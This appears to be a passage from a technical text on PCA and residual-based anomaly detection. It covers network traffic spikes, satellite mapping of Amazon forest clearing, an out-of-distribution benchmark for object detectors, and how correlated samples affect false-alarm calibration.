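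They also found a real case of the contamination described earlier, in which a short but drastic event on Geant went largely undetected. A rough calculation shows how a single interval can contaminate the subspace. If the noise has variance 1, a spike of 100 standard deviations in one of 672 intervals adds 10,000/672, or about 15, to the variance along its direction. If that puts the direction among the first M, the subspace absorbs the spike and almost none of it remains in the residual. A spike of 10 standard deviations adds only 0.15 and stays in the residual, so the monitor can catch the smaller spike and miss the larger one. With M fixed, the large spike also pushes an ordinary direction out of the subspace, and normal traffic along that direction then raises false alarms.

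Ringberg and colleagues recommend finding and removing large anomalies before applying PCA. Fitting the subspace to data from an earlier week would also prevent a new spike from affecting it, although that week may contain spikes too.

They left out one promising dataset, the traffic between every pair of Geant routers, because they required at least as many intervals as measurements. Each interval had 2,208 measurements, so they would have needed 23 days of data. The residual test does not strictly require that many intervals. For M = 10 strong directions and a flat tail, fitting on 672 independent intervals would shift the mean residual by about half a standard deviation, which could be corrected using held-out data.

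Traffic measurements from successive intervals are not independent. *Applying PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection* investigates the cause of PCA's sensitivity using data from a single router, correlating different metrics instead of different locations. It identifies correlation over time as the main problem and reports much better detection after accounting for it.

### Forest clearing in the Amazon

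The small logging demonstration described at the start is part of a much larger test, in which Castrillón-Candás and colleagues mapped tree loss across a region of about 92 by 92 kilometres in Brazil. For nominal data, they used 71 optical satellite images from December 2018 to March 2020, which they assumed showed the forest in its initial state. They then monitored the region in 161 further images, up to December 2022.

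Their system passes each pixel's residuals to a hidden Markov model, which infers the most likely sequence of underlying states, such as forest, cloud and cleared ground, from noisy observations. The system reports clearing only after nine consecutive observations are classified as cleared ground, or ten when it also uses radar, which penetrates clouds. The team chose the thresholds and run lengths by hand using about 0.3% of the region.

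To check the map, eight trained researchers judged 1,000 points from satellite images and high-resolution pictures, and a second researcher verified each judgement. Of the points, 700 came from places that the optical, radar and combined maps all marked as unchanged, and the other 300 came from places where at least one map showed clearing. Murphy and colleagues, who report the same experiment, count 740 points as intact forest and 260 as cleared.

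| Method | Training images | Overall accuracy | Clearing detected | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual, optical | 35 | 91.6% | 68.3% | 72.8% |
| Residual, optical | 71 | 93.6% | 74.8% | 80.1% |
| Residual, optical and radar | 35 | 93.3% | 71.8% | 83.9% |
| Residual, optical and radar | 71 | 94.2% | 75.2% | 86.5% |
| Radar alone | none | 87.2% | 52.1% | 86.0% |
| FNRT, optical and radar | 71 | 26.0% | 100% | 26.0% |
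| FNRT, optical and radar | 130 | 93.5% | 70.7% | 89.2% |

FNRT (Fusion Near Real-Time) is a rival method that also combines optical and radar data. With 71 training images, its accuracy is 26.0%, the same as marking all 1,000 points as cleared, since 260 of them were. It therefore failed to produce a usable map, and the gap of 68 percentage points between it and the residual method is a poor measure of how well the two separate forest from cleared land. With 130 images, FNRT nearly matches the residual method. It detects slightly less clearing, but a larger share of its alarms are correct.

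Most of the region stayed forested, which inflates the overall accuracies. They can't be simple counts over the 1,000 points, because with 260 cleared points, detecting 74.8% of them with 80.1% of alarms correct would give an accuracy of 88.6%, not 93.6%. The published figure presumably weights each point by the area it represents. It is consistent with clearing on about 15% of the area, and a map showing no clearing at all would then be about 85% accurate. On the same assumption, the optical monitor with 71 images wrongly flagged about 3% of the intact forest, and adding radar reduced this to about 2%.

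### Fitting 29 directions to 35 images

Murphy and colleagues report retaining 29 directions and give the dimension as the number of pixels in the full image, 9,219 by 9,180, or nearly 85 million. For the 35-image runs, they left out every other training image. Thirty-five complete images span at most 34 dimensions after centring, so a subspace of 29 directions would leave only five for the training residuals. The regression formula predicts that the residuals of new nominal images would be almost seven times as large as with an exact subspace, compared with 1.7 times for 71 training images.

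Clouds make the estimate worse. Castrillón-Candás and colleagues report that cloud screening removed about two-thirds of the data, so they estimated the covariance of two pixels from the images in which both were visible. On average, that is at most a third of the images, or about 24 of the 71 and 12 of the 35. A matrix assembled this way can have more nonzero eigenvalues than there were images, so software can return 29 directions, but the extra ones contain no additional information about the forest.

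Accuracy nevertheless fell by only 2.0 points with optical data and 0.9 with radar added. Clearing is in some respects an easy anomaly to detect, because it removes most of the vegetation signal at a pixel and the change usually lasts for months. The hand-set threshold can compensate for a general rise in the residuals, and the run-length rule removes many isolated errors. However, with optical data alone, the detection rate for clearing fell by 6.5 points after the training set was halved, and by the calculation above the false-alarm rate rose from about 3% to more than 4%. Performance would probably fall further for a fainter or briefer anomaly.

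The KL step may have contributed little on the checked points. When Castrillón-Candás and colleagues fed the raw vegetation index, instead of the residual, to the same kind of Markov model, overall accuracy with optical data rose from 93.1% to 96.7%, and the share of clearing detected rose from 72% to 91%. They still prefer the residual because the raw index wrongly marked large marshy areas as cleared. Wet forest and bare ground both have a low index, and the residual separates them better. The 1,000 checked points include few marshes because the team had selected them using maps made from the residual. They decided against drawing a new sample, so the evidence for the residual's advantage in marshes comes from visual inspection of the maps.

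### A benchmark on an object detector

The traffic and forest monitors examine measurements directly. An operator monitoring a neural network also wants to know whether the flagged inputs are the ones the network gets wrong. Lee, Park and Kang (2026) come closer to that situation in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, although their study is a benchmark, not a field trial. They monitor an object detector, a network that draws a box around each object in an image and names it.

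Their score, PLUM, uses the Mahalanobis distance instead of the plain residual:

1. Run the trained detector on its own training images and record 2,048 features for each box it draws.
2. Scale each feature vector to length one, and use half of the images to compute a mean for each predicted class and one shared covariance.
3. Apply Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage to the covariance.
4. Score a new box by its distance to the nearest class mean, adjusted for the box's area.
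5. Rank that score among nominal boxes of similar size that also touch, or also don't touch, the edge of the image.

The nominal images came from PASCAL-VOC, a set of everyday photographs, and BDD100K, a set of driving scenes. A quarter of the training images provided the reference boxes in step 5, about 13,500 for PASCAL-VOC and 51,000 for BDD100K. Half of the images should therefore provide about 27,000 and 102,000 boxes for the covariance, many more than the 2,048 features.

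The next table shows how much step 5 matters. Its false-alarm figures are the lowest and highest rates among the groups of boxes, against a target rate of 5%.

| Nominal data | Reference boxes | AUROC | Novel boxes missed at the 95% threshold | False-alarm rate by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC | all | 74.2 | 80.2% | 0.05% to 20.1% |
| PASCAL-VOC | same group | 93.0 | 36.7% | 0.8% to 7.5% |
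| BDD100K | all | 94.4 | 38.8% | 0% to 36.6% |
| BDD100K | same group | 96.3 | 19.1% | 2.6% to 5.8% |

A monitor that uses one threshold for every box can meet its 5% false-alarm target overall while flagging more than a third of the nominal boxes in one group, so an operator who checks only the overall rate would miss the problem. ViM, which includes the principal-subspace residual, had the same problem on the driving scenes, where its false-alarm rate reached 23% in the worst group.

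The references worked on new images, although this was not guaranteed because they came from the detector's training images. On new nominal images, PLUM flagged 4.9% of boxes for PASCAL-VOC and 5.0% for BDD100K.

Lee and colleagues also moved each box by a small random amount, as an imprecise detector might. This lowered ViM's AUROC by about 12 points but PLUM's by at most 0.6. Much of the difference may come from the choice of layer, because ViM used features from near the detector's output, while PLUM used the last layer before the parts specific to the known classes. When Lee and colleagues applied PLUM to the later layer on PASCAL-VOC, its AUROC fell from 93.0% to 65.0%. For the image classifiers that Ndiour and colleagues tested, the layer nearest the output often did best, so a designer can't assume that the best layer for one type of network is also best for another.

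The benchmark only partly measures whether the method catches network errors. The novel images contain no object from the known classes, so every box the object detector draws on them is a mistake, and flagging that box catches an error. But every box on a nominal image counts as nominal, even if the object detector named the object wrongly or found one where there was none. An alarm on such a box might be useful to an operator, but the benchmark counts it as false.

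The novel images also come from different collections than the nominal ones, so the monitor may partly be detecting the collection. With PASCAL-VOC as the nominal data and OpenImages as the novel data, PLUM separated boxes without objects from the two datasets with an AUROC of 73.5%. If only the objects mattered, the AUROC would be 50%.

### From false-alarm rates to alarms per hour

A camera monitor checks 10 inputs a second, or 36,000 an hour. If it checks each one separately, a 1% false-alarm rate gives 360 false alarms an hour. Reducing this to one a day would require a rate of about one in 864,000. Rank-based calibration would then need at least 863,999 held-out nominal inputs, which take a full day to record.

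Object detectors produce more false alarms because the monitor checks every box, and the BDD100K figures imply about 20 boxes per image. At 10 images a second and a 1% false-alarm rate per box, the monitor would raise about 7,200 false alarms an hour. At the benchmark's usual rate of 5%, it would raise about one per image.

Requiring several alarms in a row reduces false alarms less than it would if frames were independent, because successive camera frames are nearly identical and whatever raises the residual in one usually raises it in the next. With independent frames, a run of three false alarms would start at any given frame with a probability of about one in a million, or roughly once every 28 hours. Suppose instead that after a false alarm the next frame also gives one 90% of the time. The 360 flagged frames an hour then form about 36 episodes lasting an average of one second, and 29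 of them last at least three frames, so the rule removes only a fifth of the episodes.

With the same 90% persistence, requiring a longer run of 50 consecutive flagged frames would reduce the 36 episodes an hour to about one every five hours, but it would delay detection by five seconds. The forest monitor has a much longer delay for the same reason. Its images were about six days apart on average, so a run of nine takes roughly seven weeks. Even so, Castrillón-Candás and colleagues trace the optical version's false alarms to clouds and shadows that the screening missed in several consecutive images. Requiring a run prevents such false alarms only if the run lasts longer than the ordinary disturbances that raise the residual.

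### How many samples a recording is worth

Correlation also reduces the information in the nominal data. An hour of video at 10 frames a second contains 36,000 frames, but the M/N rule assumes independent samples. The leakage from a retained direction into a tail direction depends on how persistent the data are in both. Let ρ₁ and ρ₂ be the correlations between successive frames along the two directions, and let c = ρ₁ρ₂. If the correlations decay geometrically and the data are Gaussian, the effective number of samples for that leakage is

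N_eff = N(1 − c)/(1 + c).

If both correlations are 0.99, then patterns last about ten seconds, c is 0.98, and the hour of video is equivalent to about 360 independent frames. With p = 1,000, a flat tail and M = 10 strong directions, leakage then shifts the mean residual by about 0.6 standard deviations, a hundred times the shift for 36,000 independent frames. Recording for another hour would double N_eff, but recording at 20 frames a second would leave it unchanged, because the correlation between successive frames would rise to 0.995.

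If the tail consists of sensor noise that is new in every frame, ρ₂ is zero and, by the formula, all 36,000 frames count, however slowly the scene changes. An engineer can therefore learn more from the correlation between successive residuals than from that between successive images. In a network's features, both correlations may persist, since the same object in view keeps producing similar features.

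Correlation between frames also makes the threshold less accurate. If an engineer sets a 1% threshold from an hour of held-out frames, about 360 of them lie above it. If the frames are independent, the resulting false-alarm rate has a relative error of about 5%. If those 360 frames occur in the 36 episodes of the earlier example, the error is about 23%.

Samples can also be correlated within a single image. For groups of m samples with a common correlation c between the quantities being averaged, the standard correction is

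N_eff = N/(1 + (m − 1)c).

With 20 boxes per image and c = 0.1, the 102,000 boxes from BDD100K would be equivalent to about 35,000 independent boxes. If the boxes within each image were identical, they would be equivalent to only 5,000, the number of images. Lee and colleagues treat the boxes within an image as independent and acknowledge this as a limitation.

Neither formula accounts for conditions absent from the recording. A week of network traffic contains 1,008 ten-minute intervals but only one weekend, and the 71 forest images span fifteen months, little more than one cycle of seasons. An unusually dry year could raise the residual across a whole forest, and fitting the monitor to more images from the same fifteen months would not correct this.
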